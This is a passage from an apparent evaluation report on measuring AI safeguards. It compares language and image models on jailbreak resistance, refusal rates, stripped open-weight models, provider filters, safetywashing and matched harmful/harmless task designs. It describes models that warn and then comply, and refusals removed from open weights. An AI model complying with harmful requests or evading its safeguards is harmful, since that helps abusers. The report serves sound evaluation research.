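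Hadley calls every figure a lower bound because a real user can ask again. That is fair for persistent users, but the figures would be too high if the grader overrates answers, and the article gives no error rate for the grading. With about 92 responses per model, each score is also uncertain by around ten percentage points, so small differences in the ranking are unreliable.

### Are more capable models safer?

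There is a reasonable argument that more capable models should refuse more harmful requests and cause less harm. They understand requests better, so they can more easily recognise a harmful one. The most capable models also tend to come from the developers with the most money to spend on safety.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests the claim about understanding by giving ten leading models the same 500 general-knowledge questions in ten languages and comparing their accuracy with how often attacks on them succeeded. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). If understanding were the cause, a model that is unusually good at a particular language should also be unusually safe in it. But subtracting each model's and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03. This suggests that something else about the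 models and languages produced the original pattern, though the result isn't decisive because there may have been little variation in accuracy left to study.

A model can also recognise a harmful request and still comply. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, 15 per cent of responses began by refusing or warning of the danger and then supplied what the user had asked for. Better understanding makes an image model less safe if it can't refuse. Zhang and colleagues found the highest violation rates in stronger models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and HiDream, and the lowest in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and PixArt-alpha. They suggest that a better model can show how people and objects relate, which a picture of a theft requires, and can draw a logo with legible text.

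The developer seems to matter, though not necessarily because of money. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 models from 12 developers. After adjustment for scores on knowledge tests, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in one measure of safety and more than half in another. Among models from the same developer, the average correlation between knowledge and safety was close to zero.

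In Tech Against Terrorism's ranking, Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Apart from the two stripped models, two models from Mistral, a French company, ranked lowest. A developer's most capable model isn't always its safest. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights in everyday life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on safety.

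Another benchmark's results go against the argument. *ELBench* (2026), a test of models for education, found a correlation of −0.35 between general capability and safety, and its three American models were among the four least safe. But it tested only nine models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.4.

The evidence on whether larger models refuse more is just as mixed. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested five open-weight models and found that the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, was the safest, and the smallest, with 12 billion parameters, was the least safe. The models also differed in their training, so size may not be the reason. In the FAR.AI study, Llama 3.3 70B complied unusually often compared with other Llama models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and one of the three safest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b,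 a fairly small one. The paper attributes the safety of all three to their reasoning step by step before answering. But OpenAI made two of the three, so its safety training could be the explanation.

### When a failure counts as safe

Even a model that refuses more can have a higher violation rate. Suppose a weak model refuses 10 per cent of harmful requests and succeeds at 20 per cent of the rest, while a strong one refuses 60 per cent and succeeds at 90 per cent of the rest. Their violation rates are

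0.90 × 0.20 = 18 per cent

0.40 × 0.90 = 36 per cent

The weak model looks twice as safe, although it attempts more than twice as many harmful requests. If its developer makes it as skilled as the strong model without adding safeguards, its violation rate will rise to 81 per cent.

AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that involve several steps and the use of software tools, can also give weak models high safety scores. Its safety score is 1 minus the average share of each task's grading criteria that the model meets, so a failed attempt scores the same as a refusal. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on AgentHarm and two other benchmarks, the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, with 0.89. Yet it got only 30 per cent on a difficult science test where guessing would get 25. When asked to judge records of what AI agents had done, it recognised only 4 per cent of the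 harmless records as harmless.

Some of Llama's high score may come from refusals, which the official score doesn't separate from failures. Weak models don't always score well, though. Mistral Nemo did slightly worse on the science test but scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. AgentHarm therefore seems to measure willingness to some extent, but its score can't show how much of a particular model's safety comes from incompetence.

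*SABER* (2026), a benchmark for models that write and run code, records inability separately. DeepSeek V3 caused harm in 72.4 per cent of cases and was unable to find a way to do the task in 26.1 per cent. For the newer DeepSeek V3.2, harm rose to 79.6 per cent and inability fell to 13.8 per cent. The newer model caused harm more often overall, but if both rates refer to the same set of tasks, it caused harm in a slightly smaller share of the tasks it was able to do (92 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for the older model).

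Studies may disagree about whether more capable models are safer partly because they treat failed runs differently. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests how models plan long tasks on a computer, leaves out failed runs and found that models better at following instructions were generally safer. Counting failed runs as safe gives weak models an advantage. But when failed runs are left out, models are scored on different tasks, and a weak model is scored mostly on easy ones.

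### Safety scores that rise with capability

Other benchmarks have the opposite bias and favour strong models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this with 26 chat models. They collected each model's scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and rescaled them so that every test had the same mean and spread. They then combined the scores into one number:

capability of model i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ vⱼ

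Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j, and the weights vⱼ are chosen to make the combined score vary as much as possible between models. The combined score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in all 12 tests. The researchers then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
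|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GCG | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| TAP | Resistance to jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
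| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested mostly tracked capability. A developer could raise these scores just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress in safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. In this report's terms, ETHICS measures a capability, because a model can correctly label an action as wrong and still take it. The sycophancy test measures behaviour, and more capable models did worse on it.

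A safety score that correlates highly with capability is poor evidence of any work on safeguards. The property it measures can still matter, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. The strong negative correlation for hazardous knowledge is unsurprising, because that benchmark is a knowledge test with the scale reversed.

Tests of refusal are less open to safetywashing, since the three jailbreak benchmarks had weak to moderate negative correlations with capability. Wang and colleagues later found a correlation of +0.08 between knowledge and jailbreak resistance for 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 when they expanded the set to 41. The correlation may have turned positive because developers now put more work into protecting their strongest models. But the two studies used different models and attacks, and the uncertainty range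 for the +0.34 figure is wide, from +0.03 to +0.60. Neither study supports using a model's general ability to predict how well it resists misuse.

### Do safeguards make language models worse?

The opposite claim is that making a model safer makes it less capable. Safety training changes the same weights the model uses for other tasks, so it might make the model worse at them. If that loss is unavoidable, developers have to give up some capability to make a model safer.

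*Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training a model to reason step by step made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this loss, the safety tax, as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. This definition compares a model with its own earlier version, which avoids the confusion of comparing different developers' models.

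How much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training appears to depend heavily on the training examples. Developers often take these from another model, which may reason differently from the one they are training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the examples to match the model's own style. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 per cent with one set of examples and 21.2 per cent with another, without making the model less safe. Reasoning suffered more when the mismatch between the examples and the model was greater.

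Results from other training methods also suggest that models can become safer with little loss of capability. *ReSI* (2026) applied one such method to four models. For three of them, scores on a broad knowledge test changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 percentage points, and accuracy on difficult science questions stayed the same or improved. The fourth, a Ministral model, lost more. All four scored 1.3 to 2.1 points lower on following detailed instructions. Each result comes from a single run, so the smallest changes may be due to chance.

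The FAR.AI study is consistent with refusal training doing little damage to capability. If the training had merely hidden useful knowledge, undoing the training should have restored it, but accuracy barely changed. This doesn't rule out a permanent loss during the original training. Over-refusal is also a drawback, and reasoning tests don't measure it. In *ReSI*, two models became more willing to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while the other two became less willing, by 2.8 points each.

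Safeguards that resist tampering may reduce a model's abilities much more than ordinary refusal training does. Hadley would like refusals built so deeply into a model that nobody could remove them without destroying the abilities that make it worth taking. TAR, a defence with a similar aim, weakened Llama 3 8B even before any tampering. Ordinary refusal training leaves a model's abilities in place, so people can misuse those abilities once the refusals are gone.

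### The price of suppression in image models

A safeguard in an image model's weights reduces the model's capability by preventing it from drawing something. This loss matters to the extent that it also affects harmless pictures.

For filtered training data, this depends on how strict the filter is, as the contrast between Friedrich and colleagues' model and Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggested. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) gives an intermediate example. It filtered LAION-Pop, a selection of popular pictures from the same web collection, with a cut-off of 0.2 on a scale of sexual content, and more than 90 per cent of the pictures passed. Stable Diffusion 2.0 used a stricter cut-off of 0.1, though on a much larger and more varied collection.

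Quality scores can fail to show that a model can draw fewer subjects than before. If few of the test prompts asked for life studies or medical illustrations, a model could lose the ability to draw them and its average score would hardly change. In the extreme case, a developer could remove every picture of a person from the training data, which Creţu and colleagues describe as a drastic approach. This could prevent all sexual images of children, and the model might still produce excellent landscapes.

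Suppressing a concept after training can do more damage. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using everyday objects in place of harmful content. Its 5,056 prompts combined objects with sizes, colours and materials. Each model generated four pictures per prompt, and software checked whether the requested object appeared. A perfect method would score 0 for the erased concept and match the original model's score for everything else.

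| Method | Erased concept appears (%) | Other concepts appear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 |

Every method made the model much worse at drawing things it was supposed to keep, especially those closest to the erased concept. Erasing "red car", for example, affected red buses. But methods that suppressed more didn't always do more damage. RECE removed the most and preserved the second most, while SPM removed the least and did the most damage. Much of the loss therefore comes from crude methods rather than being an unavoidable effect of making a model safer. All six methods date from 2023 or 2024, and the results for older Stable Diffusion models may not carry over to current ones. TRCE, which did little damage in Zhang and colleagues' test,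 is a more hopeful example.

General quality ratings say little about this price. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* asks people to choose between two pictures made from the same prompt without knowing which models made them. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference D between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

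In one version of the leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had a rating of 1339 and the best open-weight model, Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, had 1230. With that gap, people would be expected to prefer GPT Image 2 about 65 per cent of the time. In *AnimalFarm*, GPT Image 2 refused a third of the requests for hateful pictures, so a service can refuse many harmful requests and still rank near the top. But a filter outside the weights doesn't affect the pictures it lets through, so this result doesn't show how much suppressing harmful content inside the weights reduces picture quality.

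Ratings from different dates aren't comparable either, because they depend on the other models in the ranking and on how the site calculates them. A later version from Artificial Analysis gives GPT Image 2 a lower rating, 1171, but that can't mean the published model got worse. Even within one ranking, models differ in size, training data and many other ways besides their safeguards. In a February 2026 ranking reproduced in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, three hosted FLUX.2 models rated 5 to 18 points above Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, the worst performer in Cinder's safety test, but Cinder had tested the open-weight versions of FLUX.2. An 18-point lead corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, and it doesn't show how good FLUX.2 would have been without its safeguards.

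## Designing a fair comparison between unlike models

Suppose a tester wants to know whether Z.ai's open-weight language model GLM-5.2 has stronger safety guardrails than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offers only as a service. Before choosing any prompts, the tester has to decide whether to compare the weights alone or the weights with any filters around them.

### Bare weights or a complete system

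After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI, the US testing centre, downloaded the weights and tested the model without a filter on its own servers, rather than through Z.ai's service or any other host (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). It tested the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters that the public gets.

In one test, CAISI sent each model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent them first unchanged, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. It scored compliance and detail separately, measuring detail by the share of request-specific keywords that appeared in the answer. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, which a compliance score alone would not show.

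Ten longer tasks gave the opposite result. GLM-5.2 worked as an agent, with up to 300 messages per task, to build a working attack on a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never refused. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request isn't overtly malicious. That is plausible, but the two tests also differ in form, since one uses questions and the other uses agent tasks. Adding a malicious purpose to the same ten tasks would show how much the wording matters. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could also be as high as 26 per cent.

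GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. This comparison can't show whether the American developers trained their models better or added better filters. CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer filters to measure their capabilities. Repeating the safeguard tests on those versions would have separated the two explanations.

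Artificial Analysis, the company behind the image leaderboard, made a similar choice for its Safety Index. Its *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) describes testing open-weight models locally without safety classifiers and proprietary models through their developers' services. The index combines four public tests, including a version of *FORTRESS*, with a new test of whether refusals withstand common attacks.

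This arrangement reproduces what a motivated abuser would encounter. That person can run GLM-5.2 without its filter but can't remove Anthropic's, so testing both models with a filter would make the open-weight model look safer than it is. The arrangement seems right for someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

A comparison that includes providers' filters is the wrong one for someone who wants to know which training method works better. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of help with cybersecurity, recorded 5,614 refusals for the closed models. Of these, 5,586 (99.5 per cent) came from the provider's filter or from the service passing the request to a different model, and only 28 came from the model under test. The closed models might have refused many of those requests without a filter, but the filter acted first, so the test provides almost no evidence about their training.

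Filters added by third-party hosts can also distort results. All ten refusals that *CyberDualEval* recorded for MiMo V2.6 Pro came from the hosting company's filter. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that a model's name isn't enough to identify what users get, because hosts add different filters and compress the weights to different degrees. CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 with eight bits per weight instead of sixteen, because Z.ai's own service appears to use that version. CAISI confirmed that its science and mathematics scores matched those Z.ai had published, but these scores don't show whether compression changes refusals.

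The same company's model can behave differently depending on how people access it. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) tested four models through their APIs and consumer interfaces. None of the thirty API responses contained a type of protective response the paper calls safety confirmation, but every model gave it in at least one consumer interface. Tests of the app are therefore more relevant to a parent choosing a chatbot for a child, and tests of the API to a company building on it.

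A tester with enough access can run each model both with and without its filter. The runs without filters compare the weights, and the difference between each model's two runs shows what its filter adds. A tester without that access should at least report the host, the version of the weights, any filter, and what blocked each request. There is no settled standard for reporting these details yet. In early 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, was still collecting comments on a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

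Testers also need to record when a refusal happens. In *CyberDualEval*, 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate, but Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of 246,873 tokens before it refused. By then, a user may already have a lot of useful work from the model. CAISI accounts for this in its agent tasks by counting the messages a model completes before it refuses or a filter stops it.

### Combining refusals into one score

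The Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Artificial Analysis gives more weight to refusals because the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and have no legitimate use. For such harms, wrongly answering a request is usually worse than wrongly declining one. The argument is weaker for disinformation, where the same request may have an innocent purpose.

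The formula also assumes that a model can refuse. If an ordinary weighted average gave 70 per cent to refusing harmful requests and 30 per cent to answering harmless ones, an image model without a filter would score 30 whether it produced convincing forgeries or coloured noise, because it would refuse nothing. To include such models, the index would have to count violations instead of refusals.

The index doesn't yet cover the two harms that matter most for image models. Artificial Analysis lists non-consensual sexual imagery as future work. It also leaves out manipulation because it considers the correct response a matter of judgement, and this probably excludes most disinformation too. Starting with clear cases is reasonable for a first version, since testers who disagree about what a model should refuse can't agree on its score. But a high score on the index doesn't show that a model will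 refuse to make fake nudes or false news photographs.

### Tasks that only some models can do

A single score can mislead even if a tester counts violations correctly, because not all models can do the same tasks. Suppose two image models both violate on 2 per cent of text-to-image requests, and the one that can also edit pictures violates on 20 per cent of editing requests. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds, the model that can't edit scores 2 per cent and the other scores

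(2 + 20) / 2 = 11 per cent

The second model looks more than five times as unsafe, although the two are equally safe on the only task they share. The total also depends on the tester's choice of tasks. If nine tenths of the requests were for editing, the second model would score 18.2 per cent.

A model that can't edit pictures is less useful to someone who wants to undress a person in a photograph. To measure danger, a tester could count every editing request to the first model as a failed attempt, which would give it a score of 1 per cent. To measure how well developers have guarded their models, the tester should compare only the shared task, on which both models score 2 per cent. The usual method of averaging results over whatever tasks a model can do measures neither the danger nor the strength of the safeguards.

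Published results contain the same distortion. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle both text and pictures on seven kinds of task. Three produce text and four produce a picture: from text, by editing one picture, by combining two, and through a series of edits. On text-to-image requests, the violation rate was 73.1 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen-Image and 65.8 per cent for Show-o2, so Show-o2 was safer on the one picture task they shared. But Qwen-Image could also edit, and its violation rate fell to 57.4 per cent for single edits and 53.9 per cent for a series. Its average over its three picture tasks is 61.5 per cent, which makes it look safer than Show-o2.

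*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives overall scores for models tested on between one and seven kinds of task. GPT-4o had a safety rate of 94.6 per cent on five tasks, and Gemini 2.5 had 87.2 per cent on seven. Gemini scored above 87.2 on all four tasks that involved answering questions about pictures, so the writing and drawing tasks must have lowered its overall score. GPT-4o wasn't tested on two of those, text-to-image generation and editing, because its image service wasn't available to the researchers. The paper partly addresses this problem by also comparing only the three models tested on all seven tasks, among which Gemini was clearly the safest.

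The mix of topics within a task also affects a model's score. On one of these question-answering tasks, the open-weight model Bagel gave safe answers 38.6 per cent of the time. It did worst on unethical activities, which had many prompts, and was always safe on biased opinions, which had few. Giving each of the six topics equal weight would raise its score to 51.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues use equal weights for this reason. Either method is acceptable, but a comparison has to use the same one for every model.

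A more elaborate solution is to estimate how hard each task is. CAISI does this for capabilities with item response theory, a method developed for school and psychological tests. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the probability that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. This puts models that took different but overlapping sets of tasks on one scale, without penalising those that took harder tasks.

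This works less well for safeguards, because the formula assumes that a model that does better on one task will also tend to do better on the others. In UniSAFE, GPT-5 had a violation rate of 26.4 per cent on text-to-image requests, compared with 55.8 per cent for the open-weight model OmniGen2. On a series of edits, GPT-5 had the higher rate, at 31.3 per cent compared with 17.4 per cent, perhaps because OmniGen2 loses track of long instructions. Separate results for each task are less convenient than a ranking, but they show this reversal, which a single number for each model would hide.

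### Pairing harmful tasks with harmless ones

Comparing text generation with picture generation is harder still, because no request is exactly the same task for both. For the picture tasks, Lee and colleagues wrote 781 descriptions of unsafe pictures and turned each into four requests, one for each way of producing the picture, so the intended result stays the same while the task changes. The three text tasks come from a separate set of 1,226 descriptions, so when a model violates more often in pictures than in text, the difference could come from the requests rather than the medium.

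Published results suggest that whether Bagel and Janus-Pro are safer when generating text or pictures depends on who wrote the requests. In UniSAFE, Bagel gave violating responses to 66.8 per cent of picture requests and 54.5 per cent of text requests. In Peng and colleagues' test, its responses were unsafe for 36.4 per cent of picture requests and 48.6 per cent of text requests. Janus-Pro shows the same reversal.

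A tester can reduce the problem by measuring how well each model does on matching harmless tasks. In a hypothetical test, the tester picks 100 false claims that either a news story or a photograph could support. For each claim, the tester also writes a harmless task of the same form, such as a story or picture about a real event with a similar number of people and as much legible text. An image model and a language model each attempt all 200 tasks in their own medium, with the same number of tries per task. An output counts as a success if it contains what the task required and could pass as genuine.

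| | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation tasks completed, out of 100 | 60 | 48 |
| Harmless tasks completed, out of 100 | 70 | 95 |
| Suppression | 14% | 49% |

Suppression is the share of a model's normal success that disappears when the task is harmful:

suppression = 1 − (harmful successes / harmless successes)

If a model has the skill to complete a share c of the tasks, and its safeguards stop a share s of the harmful ones, it will complete c of the harmless tasks and c × (1 − s) of the harmful ones. Dividing the harmful share by the harmless share leaves 1 − s, and subtracting that from 1 gives s. For the image model, s is 1 − 60/70, or 14 per cent, and for the language model it is 1 − 48/95, or 49 per cent. Because c cancels out, the measure can compare a model that draws badly with one that writes well.

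The violation rates alone, 60 per cent for the image model and 48 per cent for the language model, make the two look more similar than they are. The image model fails at 30 harmless tasks, so most of its 40 failures on disinformation probably have nothing to do with safety. If its developer improved its drawing until it completed 95 harmless tasks, and its suppression stayed the same, it would complete about 81 of the harmful ones. The language model already writes well, so a similar improvement would hardly change its violation rate.

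Refusals and altered outputs also count toward suppression in the same way, because both lower the number of harmful successes. An over-refusal likewise counts as a failed harmless task. For image services, *OVERT* counts both missing and completely masked pictures as refusals, and either would count as a failure here.

Suppression measures how well a safeguard distinguishes harmful tasks from harmless ones, so it misses the effect of crude safeguards that block both. Suppose a developer removes most pictures of people from the training data, and the model then completes only 20 harmless tasks and 17 harmful ones. Its suppression is 15 per cent, about the same as before, although it now produces far less disinformation. A tester should publish suppression together with both success rates, since someone who cares only about the amount of disinformation will want the violation rate. None of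 these numbers measures how much effort it would take to defeat the safeguard.

*CyberDualEval* comes fairly close to this design for cybersecurity, as it scores models on both legitimate and threatening work. Given two attempts, the three open-weight models scored between 61.9 and 68.2 per cent on safe utility and between 59.3 and 63.6 per cent on threat. If those scores are comparable, none of the three can have a suppression above 13 per cent, the figure obtained by combining the lowest threat score with the highest utility score. These models seem to help attackers almost as well as defenders.

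### Harmful tasks may be harder

A harmful task may be harder than its harmless partner. For example, a false photograph might need a recognisable politician, while the harmless one shows a stranger. Hoag and colleagues found that image models seldom produce a celebrity's likeness from a description, so an unguarded model would often fail the harmful task and appear guarded. The harmless task should therefore also require a particular public figure at a real event.

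Careful matching can't remove every difference, but a tester can measure what remains by giving the same pairs to a model without safeguards. Suppose someone removes the language model's refusals without reducing its skill, and it then completes 90 of the harmful tasks and still completes 95 of the harmless ones. The harmful tasks were slightly harder, and the corrected suppression is

1 − (48 / 95) / (90 / 95) = 1 − 48 / 90 = 47 per cent

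instead of 49. This correction is only possible for models whose weights the tester can change, or whose developer cooperates.

A baseline without the safeguard is harder to find for an image model whose safeguard is filtered training data, since an unfiltered version may not exist. The tester could use an earlier checkpoint, if the developer added safeguards later, or several other image models known to have no safeguards. If those models also complete about 60 harmful tasks for every 70 harmless ones, the 14 per cent gap in the example reflects the difficulty of the harmful tasks rather than a safeguard.

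If harmful tasks are inherently harder than harmless ones, this affects the comparison between the models only when the extra difficulty is greater in one medium than in the other. The image model keeps 86 per cent of its success on harmful tasks and the language model 51 per cent, so the image model keeps 1.7 times as much. If an unguarded model of either kind would complete 10 per cent fewer harmful tasks than harmless ones, correcting for this would lower the suppression from 14 to 5 per cent for the image model and from 49 to 44 per cent for the language model. The image model would still keep 1.7 times as much of its success.

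### A picture and a paragraph may do unequal harm

One convincing photograph may mislead more people than one article, or the article may do more damage because it supplies names and reasons. This uncertainty affects any claim about which model is more dangerous, but it has little effect on the suppression measure, which compares pictures only with pictures and text only with text.

Many testers grade severity, but the scale they use can bias the comparison. Lee and colleagues rate a refusal 0, a harmless output 1, a moderately harmful one 2 and a very harmful one 3, then average the ratings. On one of their text tasks, an early model called Show-o produced no violations and averaged 1.00. GPT-5 produced violations on 5.5 per cent of the same requests but averaged 0.42, because it refused many of the others. Show-o therefore looks more than twice as risky as GPT-5. An image model that never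 refuses can't score below 1. Rating harmless outputs 0, the same as refusals, would fix this.

Severity also depends on the kind of harm. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced hateful pictures for 70 per cent of the relevant requests and FLUX.1-dev for 62 per cent. But only 1.7 per cent of all harmful pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were clearly realistic, compared with 30.9 per cent of those from FLUX.1-dev. If these shares hold for hateful pictures, 100 requests would give about one realistic picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and about 19 from FLUX.1-dev. A hateful cartoon can do harm without looking real, but a fake news photograph has to look real, so FLUX.1-dev is the greater concern for disinformation.

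Because no formula converts the harm of a picture into the harm of a story, a tester can report the ratio at which the conclusion would change. In the invented example, the image model produces 60 false pictures and the language model 48 false stories, so the image model does more harm if an average picture does more than 0.8 times as much damage as an average story (48/60). Readers can then judge for themselves whether it does. An experiment that showed people the pictures and stories and measured how much their beliefs changed would give that judgement some basis, at least for disinformation. It wouldn't help with intimate imagery, where the harm falls on the person depicted and doesn't depend on whether viewers believe the picture.

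### How many pairs are enough

With 100 pairs, chance alone can produce large differences. Let h and b be the shares of harmful and harmless tasks that a model completes, and n the number of pairs. An approximate 95 per cent range for the ratio h/b runs from

(h / b) × e^(−1.96 × SE) to (h / b) × e^(1.96 × SE)

where

SE = √[(1 − h) / (n × h) + (1 − b) / (n × b)]

For the image model, the standard error is 0.105 and the ratio lies between 0.70 and 1.05, so its suppression could be from −5 to 30 per cent. Because this range includes zero, the model may have no safeguard. The language model's suppression lies between 38 and 59 per cent.

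The difference between the models is more certain than the image model's own figure. The range for the factor of 1.7 is 1.3 to 2.3, which excludes 1. The raw violation rates differ by 12 points with an uncertainty of about 14 points, so the tester can't tell from them which model violates less. If the success rates stayed the same, the tester would need roughly 180 pairs to establish that the image model has any suppression. The formula treats the two halves of each pair as independent. If a hard harmless task usually has a hard harmful partner, an analysis that uses the pairing will give narrower ranges.

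When a model is weak, the only real way to get a more precise result is to test more pairs. If an image model completed 10 harmless tasks and 8 harmful ones from 100 pairs, its suppression would be 20 per cent, with a range from −94 to 67. Such a model can't do much harm yet, but the test can't show whether its safeguards would still work after it improved. Judges' errors add to the uncertainty.

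### Does a model that understands more show more restraint?

Some newer image generators are built on language models. They understand requests better, which might also make them less likely to produce unsafe images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five such multimodal models (Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U) with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version. With every external filter turned off, each model made ten pictures for each of 1,184 prompts meant to produce sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political content. An OpenAI classifier then labelled the 82,880 pictures safe or unsafe.

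The multimodal models produced unsafe pictures more often than the diffusion models. On 30 long, detailed prompts, the average rate was 28 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20 per cent for Turbo, while the multimodal models ranged from 30 per cent for TokenFlow to 61 per cent for Janus Pro. With Chinese translations of the same prompts, both diffusion models scored zero because they couldn't process the Chinese text, but the rate was still 20 per cent for Janus Pro and 24 per cent for VILA-U.

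Leng and colleagues suspected that the diffusion models often failed to understand the English prompts too. They took 50 prompts with complicated language from the message board 4chan and replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large returned damaged pictures, such as garbled text or meaningless patches, for 80 per cent of the unsafe versions and 75.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and Turbo did so for 66 and 66.5 per cent. No multimodal model exceeded 5.5 per cent on either version. Since harmless wording helped so little, the damage must come mainly from poor comprehension rather than a safeguard. The classifier labelled 99.4 per cent of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe, so poor comprehension made the diffusion models appear safer.

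These pairs are a partial version of the matched design. They show which pictures were damaged, but not how many of the intact ones contained what the prompt asked for. The supplement to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* gives unsafe rates from a second classifier for all 500 of the 4chan prompts. Dividing each rate by the share of intact pictures gives a rough estimate of how often a model's intact pictures were unsafe.

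| Model | Unsafe (%) | Damaged (%) | Unsafe among intact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.2 | 80.0 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 7.6 | 66.0 | 22 |
| TokenFlow | 8.0 | 0 | 8 |
| Bagel | 10.6 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Janus | 10.7 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Janus Pro | 14.1 | 0 | 14 |
| VILA-U | 38.7 | 0 | 39 |

Turbo moves from second safest to second least safe. The estimate is crude because the researchers measured damage on only 50 prompts, chosen for their difficulty, and the full set probably caused less damage. But it shows that the diffusion models' apparent safety on these prompts may be a poor guide to how they handle requests they understand.

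The difference between the two kinds of model is also less consistent than the paper suggests. By the second classifier, Janus produced fewer unsafe pictures than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on two of the five prompt sets. FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion model that the researchers added in the supplement, had a higher unsafe rate than Janus on the same two sets. The researchers also cite DALL·E 2's very low rates to support their conclusion, but DALL·E 2 ran behind OpenAI's filters while the other models had none, so its rates can't show anything about diffusion models themselves.

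The study gives no sign that understanding makes a model more restrained. However, two of the models, TokenFlow and VILA-U, couldn't decline in words because they can't write text while generating pictures. When the researchers asked the other three to rephrase the 30 long prompts, all three toned them down. Janus Pro toned them down the most, lowering an automatic toxicity score from 0.37 to 0.12, but it also drew the most unsafe pictures from the same 30 prompts.

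Peng and colleagues found a similar split in refusals. Janus-Pro refused 40 per cent of malicious requests for text and another multimodal model, Tar-1.5B, refused 50 per cent, but neither refused any requests for pictures. The researchers attribute this to the design of open models, which separates the part that generates pictures from the part that could produce a refusal. Training a language model to generate pictures may also weaken its written refusals. Qwen2.5-7B responded safely to 98 per cent of malicious text requests, compared with 66 per cent for Tar-7B and 51 per cent for Bagel, both built on it. For such requests, the combined probability of first words that lead to a safe response was 94 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 17 per cent for Tar-7B and almost zero for Bagel.

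Lee and colleagues asked each model whether its own output was unsafe, and most models' answers agreed with the outside judges only about 60 per cent of the time. GPT-5 produced the least harmful outputs but was also poor at recognising the harmful ones, so better recognition alone can't explain its lower risk. Its refusals to write text usually came from the model itself, while its refusals to generate images always came from the system around the model.
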